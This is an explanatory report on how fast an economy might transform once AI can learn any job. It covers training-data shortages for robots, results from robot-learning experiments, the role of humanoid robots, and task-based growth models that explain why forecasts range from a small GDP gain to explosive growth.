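# How fast an economy could change once AI is no longer limited by data, and the part humanoid robots would play

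## The question: what happens to an economy after AI can learn any job

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to write, translate and program from trillions of words of human text. A robot arm learns to fold shirts from recordings of robot arms folding shirts. People have written a great deal but recorded very little robot activity, so the shortage of examples limits AI much more in physical work than in desk work.

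Suppose that shortage ended, and AI systems could learn any job, from plumbing to programming, about as readily as a new employee does. The economy would at first still have the same factories, offices and building sites. Economists, robotics researchers and forecasters disagree widely about how quickly it would then change. They also disagree about how much the pace would depend on the supply of humanoid robots, or androids, which are machines of roughly human form meant to work in places and with tools made for people.

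### Two shortages of examples

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, at about 7,000 bytes of plain text a page and four bytes a token. Villalobos and colleagues then discarded the low-quality majority and scaled up the rest, because developers can usefully train a model on the same text several times. The largest training sets of the time held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, close to the paper's median date of 2028 for using up the stock. Its 80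 per cent range runs from 2026 to 2032.

The same group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections, and that training on the same text more than once does little harm. So the limit depends on training methods as well as on how much people write, and it may move again.

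Robots have no comparable stock of training data to use up. As Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains, almost any passage of text can serve as a training example, because the developer can hide the next word and have the model guess it. A robot needs recordings that pair what its cameras saw at each moment with the position of its joints and the movement that came next. Developers usually make these by teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through the task by remote control. Every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, and only a fraction of it is useful for training.

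*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, by the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperation dataset reported by then came to about one year. Data collection has sped up a lot since. Under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", the startup Generalist AI announced 270,000 hours of real-world object handling, about 31 years of continuous recording, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It gave The Robot Report a figure of half a million hours, or 57 years, for its next model. These are the company's claims about its own product. Outsiders have much less data to work with, since the largest openly available robot dataset holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot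 startups are trying everything they can think of*.

Even 57 years is less than a thousandth of Goldberg's yardstick. But the yardstick assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a chatbot needs text, and nobody has shown that it does. Hours are also a crude measure because they don't reflect how varied the data is. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data, all of it from machines that sort parcels. A general-purpose robot needs data from a variety of tasks, objects and surroundings, which is harder to collect than more hours of the same task. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar complaint from robot makers in China. The supply of recordings is growing quickly, they said, but purpose-built collection sites lack the complexity of actual factories.

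Whether a way past the text limit would also help robots depends on the method. Villalobos and colleagues name three candidates. One is synthetic data, examples that AI systems generate themselves. As of 2024, it had worked reliably only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The counterpart for robots is simulation, which works well for walking but badly for handling objects, because friction, soft materials and shifting contacts are hard to model. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Another candidate is learning from other kinds of data. YouTube holds some 35,000 years of video, much of it of people using their hands, but video contains no motor commands, and software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from flat images.

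The remaining candidate is a method that learns more from each example, and it could help with both shortages. If an AI system needed only as many demonstrations as an apprentice does, neither shortage would hold it back. A better way to generate programming exercises, by contrast, would do little to help a robot handle a wet glass.

For this reason, it helps to distinguish two capability thresholds: the point at which AI can do most cognitive work at a competitive cost, and the point at which it can do the same for physical work. The cognitive threshold may well come years earlier. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how automated industry might grow, predicts this order for three reasons. Documents and meeting notes already record how people do desk work, cognitive tasks in key fields such as AI research are less wide-ranging, and purely virtual tasks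 avoid the frictions of the physical world.

### Three clocks

An AI system can reach a new capability in a laboratory before it affects the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. In the report's example, a researcher who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

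Three delays affect how fast AI can change an economy that needs robots as well as software. The first is the time until AI can learn any job. The second is the time firms and public bodies take to change how they work, which includes redesigning jobs, rewriting contracts and settling who is liable when a machine hurts someone. The third is the time it takes to build the robots and the factories that make them. This report assumes the first delay is over and covers the other two.

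Better AI speeds up only some parts of reorganisation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast technological progress would demand of institutions, gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, a requirement that more computing power would not shorten. However, Sarma and colleagues observe that software can reach users almost at once, as ChatGPT did, and that capable AI systems might help firms adopt them. The decades that factories took to benefit from electricity may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

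Robots are slow to build for a different reason. Each one needs motors, gears and an assembly line, while a developer who has trained one capable AI system can run millions of copies of it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds that a new factory takes six to nine months at the fastest in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

Firms can plan for robots before they have them, and investors can pay for factories before the physical threshold is reached. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in the first eleven months of 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). But AI can't take over a job that needs a robot body until the firm is ready and the robots have been built. A warehouse that is ready for a thousand robots can automate only the work of ten if the manufacturer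 can deliver only ten.

### What would count as a transformation

Some writers measure economic change by the growth of GDP, the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often define "transformative AI" as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. Other writers measure physical output (the quantity of goods, energy and structures), the share of tasks that machines perform, or the number of people in work. These measures can move separately. For instance, Forethought expects an early phase in which AI has taken over desk work and many people do manual work under its direction, so employment could stay high during an upheaval.

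GDP and physical output need the most care to distinguish, because they diverge when goods become cheap. Suppose people spend 20 of every 100 dollars on manufactured goods and 80 on services such as nursing and teaching. Robots then make ten times as many goods, the price of each good falls to a tenth, and services don't change. People still spend 20 dollars on goods and 80 on services, so GDP at current prices stays the same even though factories make ten times as many goods.

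Real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes, rises in this example, but how much it rises depends on which prices statisticians use as weights. At the old prices, output goes from 100 to 280. If statisticians keep updating the weights as prices fall, roughly as US statisticians do each year, goods keep a weight of one fifth, and real GDP grows by a factor of 10 to the power 0.2, or about 1.6. By the same arithmetic, doubling physical output in a year adds about 15 per cent to real GDP when goods make up a fifth of spending, but only 1.4 per cent when they make up a fiftieth. The gap between growth in physical output and growth in real GDP closes if buyers want ever more goods as the price falls, for example because they use the new machines to build more machines. So forecasts of explosive physical output and forecasts of modest GDP growth may conflict less than they seem to.

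### Doubling times and falling costs

Growth rates this far apart are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate g per year doubles in 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The formula is slightly different for growth that compounds once a year, and the difference starts to matter at high rates.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
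|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 0.7 a year, continuous | about 1 year | about 1,100 times |

Two per cent a year is an ordinary growth rate for a rich country. A continuous rate of 0.7 a year comes to slightly more than 100 per cent growth over twelve months, rather than 70 per cent, because growth compounds. For robots, the doubling time depends on what is counted. Denain and Rivière estimate that yearly production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but they doubt the trend means much because the base is so small. By Forethought's count, the world's stock of robots of all kinds took six years to double most recently, which is about 12 per cent growth a year.

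An experience curve describes a product whose unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20 per cent, a robot that costs $100,000 when makers have built 10,000 will cost $80,000 when they have built 20,000 and $64,000 when they have built 40,000.

### Why the human form matters

People built stairs, door handles, forklifts and screwdrivers for human bodies. A robot with a similar reach, height and grip could in principle take over a job in an existing workplace without anyone rebuilding the workplace, so reorganisation would take less time. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid for this reason. Humanoid robots may also have an advantage in training data, since recordings of human hands are plausibly easier to use for a machine that has something like hands. Understanding AI describes a startup that offered to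 clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work from cameras under the cleaners' caps and sell the footage to robotics companies.

The case for other shapes is at least as practical. A human-shaped robot is a complicated machine with many precise joints, and plenty of jobs need only some of them. A wheeled base with two arms is enough on a flat floor, and a driverless taxi doesn't need a humanoid at the wheel. Forethought itself expects large gains in efficiency once engineers stop designing equipment around the human body. Manufacturers already make far more robots in other shapes. Denain and Rivière estimate that they made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, against 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, though most of the wheeled ones were vacuum cleaners. Some counts of humanoids also include models that roll on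 wheels, so two production figures may not be comparable. Given these alternatives, a shortage of humanoids would slow an economy only to the extent that other machines, and people directed by AI, could not do the work instead.

### The range of answers

The lowest published estimate of AI's effect on output, from one growth model, is about one per cent extra over a decade. At the high end, Forethought tentatively estimates that a fully automated robot industry would take about a year to double for the first time. These estimates are of different quantities and rest on very different assumptions about what AI can do.

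No one has observed an economy beyond the physical threshold, so every estimate extrapolates from something else. Robot-learning experiments measure how many examples a machine needs to learn a new task. Growth models calculate how total output changes when machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest, and the result depends on how easily one can replace the other. Some researchers estimate how fast an automated industry could copy itself from industrial accounts, which record how much machinery a factory needs for each year's production. The main evidence for the reorganisation clock is historical, above all the spread of electricity and computers. The evidence for the machine-building clock comes from wartime production drives, estimates of how many gearboxes and factories the world could supply, and the few robots that already do paid work. Surveys, prediction markets and scenarios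 combine all of this into dates and probabilities, so disagreements about each part carry over into them.

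## Robot-learning experiments: how far the shortage of data has been overcome

The usual measure of the data gap between chatbots and robots is Goldberg's 100,000 years, which comes from converting data into time. Goldberg credits the conversion to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics startup, and doesn't show the steps, but the text part is easy to reconstruct. Ten trillion tokens are about 8 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need 33 billion minutes, or about 63,000 years, and the images would add to that.

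An hour of reading and an hour of robot recordings aren't equal, although the comparison treats them as if they were. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words. An hour of recordings from a robot that logs its joint positions 50 times a second contains 180,000 sets of positions plus the video, although most sets barely differ from the one before.

Goldberg also says that at the collection rate of the time, about one year of data per year, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. But Generalist AI has claimed 57 years of recordings, and if that stock doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years around 2037, after about eleven doublings. To find out how much data a robot needs, researchers train models on different amounts and test how well the robots work.

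### How developers train a robot

Developers usually begin with a model that already handles pictures and language. Physical Intelligence built the model described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Gemma 3 could already recognise a toaster and answer questions about it, but it could not move anything.

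The team then gathered recordings of robots at work, many of them from teleoperation, and annotators added descriptions such as "open the fridge door". During training, the model receives the camera images, the joint positions and the description, and predicts the next 50 commands, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The training software compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference.

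A smaller network of 860 million parameters produces the commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a smooth movement. The random start helps because there is often more than one right way to do a task. If half the operators lifted a cup by the handle and half by the rim, a network that averaged their movements would reach for a point in between. A network that starts from different random numbers each time can settle on either. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then looks again and makes a new prediction.

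A model that learns by copying operators also copies their mistakes, so Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. They then prompted the trained model for a quality of 5 with no mistakes. To test this on folding laundry, they trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings, and on all of them. The models trained with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those trained without labels could get worse. Some of the data shortage may therefore have come from developers throwing away recordings that a better method can use.

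### Four ways to get more data

More teleoperation is the simplest way to get more data, but it's expensive, and it limits the robot to learning from what operators can do through it, which is much less than they can do with their own hands. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Rodney Brooks quotes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), points out that operators can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Judging from videos, he estimates their precision at 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold towels.

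Simulation needs no operator, but it is still poor at modelling contact, and researchers are wary of using it even to test robots. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reports strong scores on simulated benchmarks but warns that they can't directly establish how a robot will perform in the real world.

Video of people looks more promising than it did when Goldberg wrote. Researchers now train models on thousands of hours of first-person footage instead of relying on YouTube clips. *EgoScale* (2026) used between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of it. The model's error in predicting human actions fell by about the same amount each time the hours doubled, and robots that started from the better models also did better at real tasks. This trend lets developers estimate the benefit of more footage, but it also means that each further improvement of the same size takes twice as much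 footage as the last.

*Motus2* (2026) measures how much such footage can add. A robot attempted five dexterous tasks, including screwing in a light bulb, 20 times each. When the researchers took an ordinary video-generation model and trained it on the target robot's own data, the robot never succeeded. Pretraining on first-person video raised the average success rate to 51 per cent, and an extra stage of training on robot data raised it to 84 per cent. The robot still needed recordings from robots in addition to the video.

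Human video can hurt learning when there is too little data. For *UniWAM* (2026), researchers trained models on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot recordings, with and without an equal amount of first-person human video. They concluded that with little data, the differences between human and robot bodies interfere with learning, and that with a lot of data, the model may learn what the two have in common. Human video also contains no record of how hard the person was gripping, however much footage there is.

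The remaining source of data is the robot's own experience. Goldberg favours this source, citing Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel sorters of his own company, Ambi Robotics, which collect data while they earn money. However, a robot has to be useful before anyone will pay for its work, and a general-purpose robot isn't useful until it has the data. Goldberg proposes combining machine learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, so that robots become reliable at one narrow job first and then move on to related ones. A well-funded company can also buy robots just to collect data.

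Physical Intelligence took a related approach in November 2025 with π*0.6, a model that improved at particular tasks through reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Ai and colleagues then trained π0.7 partly on recordings of robots trained this way. When they trained it without any recordings of robots working on their own, it did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, with the biggest loss in speed.

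Since the early forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, developers of language models have relied much more on having models attempt thousands of mathematical or programming problems while a computer checks the answers. By August 2026, according to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. A shortage of text matters less where answers are easy to check. Robots gain less from this method because they have to practise in real time. A thousand attempts at a five-minute task take one robot three and a half days, and a person or machine has to judge each attempt and put the objects back.

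### Unfamiliar rooms, robots and tasks

Physical Intelligence argued in its announcement of *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics, more than dexterity, is getting a robot to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting. This ability also matters most for the economy, since a robot that needs a new dataset for every kitchen would spread slowly.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as to put items away or wipe up a spill. They report that it followed a high share of the instructions and clearly beat earlier models from the same company.

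The company also tested whether a skill carries over to a different machine. It had recorded a lot of laundry folding on small, light robot arms but none on a pair of heavy industrial arms, which are longer and harder for operators to control. With π0.7, the industrial arms folded a T-shirt successfully in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten of the company's best operators, who had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts when they tried the task on the same arms for the first time. The robot gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators of the small arms usually approached it at an angle.

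This result is impressive, but it compares the model with people operating a robot. Someone folding a shirt by hand would set a much higher standard. Speed is also a weakness. When Physical Intelligence announced *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a service that lets other companies use its models, it showed footage of a customer's robot in Utah played at double speed.

New tasks are harder for robots than new rooms. π0.7 could scoop rice into a cooker or wipe a pair of headphones without any robot recordings of those tasks. It rarely managed to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, because the job has several stages and takes up to five minutes. It usually succeeded when a person talked it through steps such as opening the air fryer and picking up the sweet potato. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success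 rates of 5 per cent without guidance and 95 per cent with it.

The team then trained a second model on the spoken instructions from these sessions, so that it could give the instructions in the person's place. The robot did about as well as before, without any new recordings of movements. If this works more widely, it could greatly reduce the data needed, because talking a robot through a job is far quicker than steering it through hundreds of repetitions.

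It is hard to say how new these tasks were. Similar appliances appeared in the human video and outside datasets the team used, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they find it difficult to measure how far a test instruction departs from the training data. Outsiders can't easily check either because, as Exame notes, robotics has no widely accepted benchmark and the company compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models.

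One of their side experiments tested how much variety in the data matters. They trained one version of the model without the 20 per cent of robot data that covered the widest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20 per cent. Both versions learned from the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied data did much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

### How success grows with data

AgiBot's team ran the most informative scaling experiment of 2026 so far, though it too tested its own robots. The team trained four versions of its model on 300 to 30,000 hours of demonstrations and had each version attempt each of 100 short tasks, such as pouring, stacking and wiping, ten times. The rooms, lighting and objects were new to the model, and it got no extra training for the test. The team repeated the experiment on a second type of robot that had supplied less than 2 per cent of the training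 data.

| Hours of demonstrations | Success on the main robot | Success on the second robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

Success was still rising at 30,000 hours of data, which is about 3.4 years of continuous recording. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports that success rose as data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, on 25 tasks and three types of robot. More data therefore helps, but the amount still needed is a problem.

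On AgiBot's main robot, the odds of success (successes per failure) roughly doubled for every tenfold increase in data. If that continued, the robot would need nearly 15,000 years of recordings to succeed nine times in ten. At the faster pace between the table's last two rows, it would need about 1,200 years. These extrapolations are crude, partly because the table shows only the effect of the last stage of training. All four versions began with components already trained on tens of thousands of hours of video and robot movement. Better methods would also reduce the amount of data needed. Still, 1,200 years is about twenty times what Generalist AI claims to have.

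The type of recording seems to matter more than the total number of hours. Wiping and sweeping are similar motions, but the robot succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts at wiping, after 824 hours of examples, and in 3.3 per cent of attempts at sweeping, after 65 hours. Across 19 groups of skills, having ten times as many hours of a particular skill was associated with odds of success about seven times as high. This could be partly because the common skills are also the easy ones. But AgiBot's team point out that individual skills improved as their data grew, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

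The results for language were similar. The robot usually found the right object when the instruction named its colour or shape, but when the instruction was something like "take the second object from the left", it reached for the right one in only 13 per cent of trials. Such phrases made up 0.13 per cent of the training instructions, whereas a new employee who can count would need no practice to follow them.

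Skills carried over much better from one robot to another. The second robot flipped objects successfully in 20 per cent of attempts with only 1.2 hours of its own recordings of that skill, and Ai and colleagues found similar transfer with their shirts. The two experiments suggest that today's models need far less new data to control a new body than to learn a new skill. If so, a maker of humanoid robots could make good use of recordings from simple arms, which would weaken the argument that the human form has a special advantage in training data.

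Even a 90 per cent success rate would be too low for most paid work. *GE-Act 2.0* and *π0.7* measure whether a robot can do a task at all, but an employer cares how often it fails. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including fitting a peg into a hole, using demonstrations generated by computer programs. It found that the failure rate follows a power law, falling in proportion to N^(−b), where N is the amount of data and b is a constant for the task. If b were 0.5, cutting failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would take 100 times as much data.

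Under their other law, which concerns precision, the logarithm of the data a task needs rises linearly with 1/(P − c), where P describes the required precision and c is another constant. As P approaches c, the data needed grows without limit. If this holds outside the three test tasks, robots could not learn the most precise work just from more demonstrations, and would need better sensors or a different way of learning.

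Ambi's parcel-sorting robots show what it currently takes to make a robot highly reliable. According to Goldberg, they have sorted more than 100 million packages in 22 years of machine time, or about 520 an hour, and they drop a few an hour, a failure rate below 1 per cent. Reaching that reliability took more than six times as much data as AgiBot's largest run and a lot of conventional engineering, and it depended on the job hardly varying.

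### The dispute over touch and general intelligence

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already worked out how to record, store and replay them. Telephone engineers, for example, had to find out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, and speech-recognition systems still build on what they learned. But no established technology can record and replay what a hand feels. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip.

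He illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long.

The videos don't entirely support Brooks, because the woman in them did light the match. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed and needed few breaks could do in a 168-hour week about what a person does in 42 hours. When a reader made a similar point, Brooks replied that he was arguing that robots won't learn such tasks at all with current methods, not that they would be too slow.

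Some results since then count against that claim. Brooks had cited Holson's "humanoid robot Olympics", fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do. Three months later, under the heading "Robot Olympics", Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of very difficult manipulation tasks after extra training for them. π0.7 then made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a shirt inside out with no extra training, about as well as models that the company had trained only for those tasks. The company's robots have cameras and two-fingered grippers, which are far simpler than human hands.

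But a camera can't help a robot find the right object inside a bag, which is one of Brooks's examples of what factory workers do all the time. AgiBot's robots also failed to pull a zip in all 240 attempts. This might be because a zip needs a precise pinch and a steady pull, which are hard to control without touch, or because the training data contained only 16 hours of data on zips. Training on a few hundred more hours would help to tell the two explanations apart.

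Binder reaches the opposite conclusion from Brooks. He asks what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job would already have mastered spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, so it could also operate a robot. If so, AI would reach the physical capability threshold soon after the cognitive one. He also considers existing hardware good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with cable-operated split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

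None of the experiments can refute this argument, because no AI system today can do every remote job, but they help to show how capable robots would be if it is right. Steering a robot remotely is a remote job, so an AI system that met Binder's condition could by definition do it as well as a human operator. The ten operators with the industrial arms failed to fold the shirt about one time in five. They would surely improve with practice, but they would still be working without a sense of touch. Binder says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, which suggests that it was slower or more expensive than sending someone.

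His examples also show less about hardware than he suggests. An amputee with a split hook can still feel the load through the rest of the arm, as the woman with the numb fingertips could. AgiBot's main robot often dropped cups while shaking them because its gripper couldn't hold a large container firmly. The second robot, which had a wider gripper, did better. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

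Binder answers that robots needn't work the way people do. A drill can be built into the arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip it, and a factory designed for machines needs much less dexterity than one designed for hands. His argument is therefore strongest for new factories and weakest for humanoid robots meant to do existing jobs. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Brooks mostly denies that today's humanoids will match human hands, while Binder mostly claims that intelligent machines could produce goods without matching them. Their main disagreement is over how much of the world's physical work a good remote operator could do, which has been studied much less than tasks such as folding shirts.

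### What would show that the limit is gone

Physical Intelligence announced a service in October 2026 that is a good example of current practice. Customers upload data from their own robots and then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for their particular application. The company says its latest model needs less data for this than earlier ones did. How much data a customer needs for a new job, and how well the robot then does it, would be a better guide to progress than the size of any dataset.

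The data limit would be over only if that amount fell to roughly what a new employee gets, which is a day or so of explanation and a few demonstrations. A test of this would need dozens of workplaces the developer had never seen and jobs it had not chosen, including some that people do by feel. Someone other than the developer would have to run the test and count failures over weeks of work instead of ten attempts.

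## Growth models: why some predict a small gain and others an explosion

Economists use growth models to estimate how AI that can learn any job would change total output. These models are sets of equations that link an economy's output to the people, machines and knowledge it uses. Published results range from about one per cent of extra GDP over a decade to growth that becomes infinite within six years. Most of the models have a similar core, so a few assumptions explain most of the gap.

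### Output as a combination of tasks

In a task-based model, production combines many tasks, such as designing a kitchen, cutting the wood and driving the cupboards to the customer. People do some tasks and machines do others. When AI takes over a task, far more of it can get done, because it is easier to add machines than people. The effect on total output depends on how well the plentiful tasks can make up for the scarce ones.

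Economists usually write this with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × (w₁X₁^ρ + w₂X₂^ρ + … + wₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output and A is general productivity, meaning how much the economy gets out of a given amount of work. There are n tasks. X₁ is how much of the first task people and machines complete, and w₁ is that task's weight. The weights add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and ρ (rho) expresses σ in the form the formula uses. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, just as a taxi needs one driver and gains nothing from a second. When σ is one, the formula becomes a product, Y = A × X₁^w₁ × X₂^w₂ and so on, which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

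Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, cognitive and physical work. A and the starting amount of each task are one, so output is also one. AI then makes cognitive work 100 times more plentiful, while physical work stays the same.

- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98.
- With σ = 1, output is the square root of 100 × 1, which is 10.
- With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)² = 30.25.

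| Elasticity | Cognitive work × 100 | Cognitive work × 10,000 | Both kinds of work × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 100 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much thinking AI does. Architects could draw 100 times as many plans, but the same builders would have to build the houses. Every elasticity below one gives a ceiling, which rises steeply as the elasticity approaches one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. In the two-task example, those values would give ceilings of 1.8 and about 103. Even this wide range is only a rough guide, because capital and labour are not the same pair as cognitive and physical work.

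### Weak links

The best-known use of this idea is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which treats AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, an economy in this model can automate nearly everything and still grow at a limited rate, because the remaining tasks hold it back. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of costs. In the two-task example with an elasticity of 0.5, physical workers' share of all income rises from half to 99 per cent.

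Charles Jones returned to the subject in 2026 and called such tasks weak links. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes his paper as contrasting explosive futures with ones limited by bottlenecks. Weak links limit growth even if AI becomes extremely good at a valuable activity. Suppose software makes up 2 per cent of the economy, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI makes software unlimited and free. Total output would rise by only about 2 per cent, because everything else would be as scarce as before.

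### Acemoglu's one per cent

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) predicts a small gain mainly because it assumes that AI will affect few tasks. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over or assist with within ten years by the average cost saving on each. AI could do or assist with about a fifth of work, and he estimated that firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of that, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, and GDP rises by about 1 per cent once firms have made the extra investment.

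For changes this small, multiplication works well whatever the elasticity of substitution, so the answer depends almost entirely on the two inputs. If AI cut the cost of every task in the economy by the same 14 per cent, productivity would rise by about 14 per cent or slightly more. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that the low estimates in the literature are based only on the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AI that can do nearly everything. Acemoglu's figure applies to an economy that has reached neither capability threshold, so it is a poor guide to one that has passed both.

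### Where robots enter

In a task-based model, robots add to the supply of physical work. The value of this extra work depends on whether cognitive work is already plentiful. Suppose robots double the amount of physical work in the two-task economy.

| Elasticity | Gain in output before AI makes cognitive work plentiful | Gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 98% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 8% |

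If cognitive and physical work are hard to substitute for each other, cognitive AI makes robots far more valuable, and output soon grows only as fast as the supply of physical work. If they are easy to substitute, the economy needs few robots because companies can use cognitive work instead, for example by designing products that need less assembly.

People who lose desk jobs can also take up physical work. In the example, if half the workforce starts in desk jobs and all of them move, physical work doubles, which raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. This can happen only once, and after that only machines can add more. To raise output by 10 per cent, a country near its ceiling with ten million people in physical work would need robots that do the work of about a million more. The world made an estimated 16,000 humanoids in 2025, although other machines, such as driverless lorries, could do some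 of this work too.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a more general definition of bottleneck work. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods, all of which involve a lot of physical work. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests it might include crafts, hospitality and customer support. The economy can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed, and the price of that work will not rise very far.

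Under this definition, a task can be a bottleneck without imposing a ceiling. With an elasticity of one, the two-task economy has no ceiling, but physical work is still a bottleneck because an extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable as cognitive work grows.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power and that computing power grows without limit. He proves that AI eventually works on every bottleneck task, although people may still do some of the work. If AI did only half of these tasks, output from that half would keep growing while output from the half left to people stayed fixed, so the economy would gain more by moving some computing power to the tasks that people do. Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, human work adds to what machines produce instead of multiplying it, and output grows at the same rate as computing power.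 People still earn wages, but employers will pay them no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work, so wages fall towards zero as a share of total income.

Robots barely appear in this result. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines are needed, and he treats physical work as something that can be produced with a combination of energy and computing power. That is reasonable for the distant future, but it leaves out the time it takes to build the machines.

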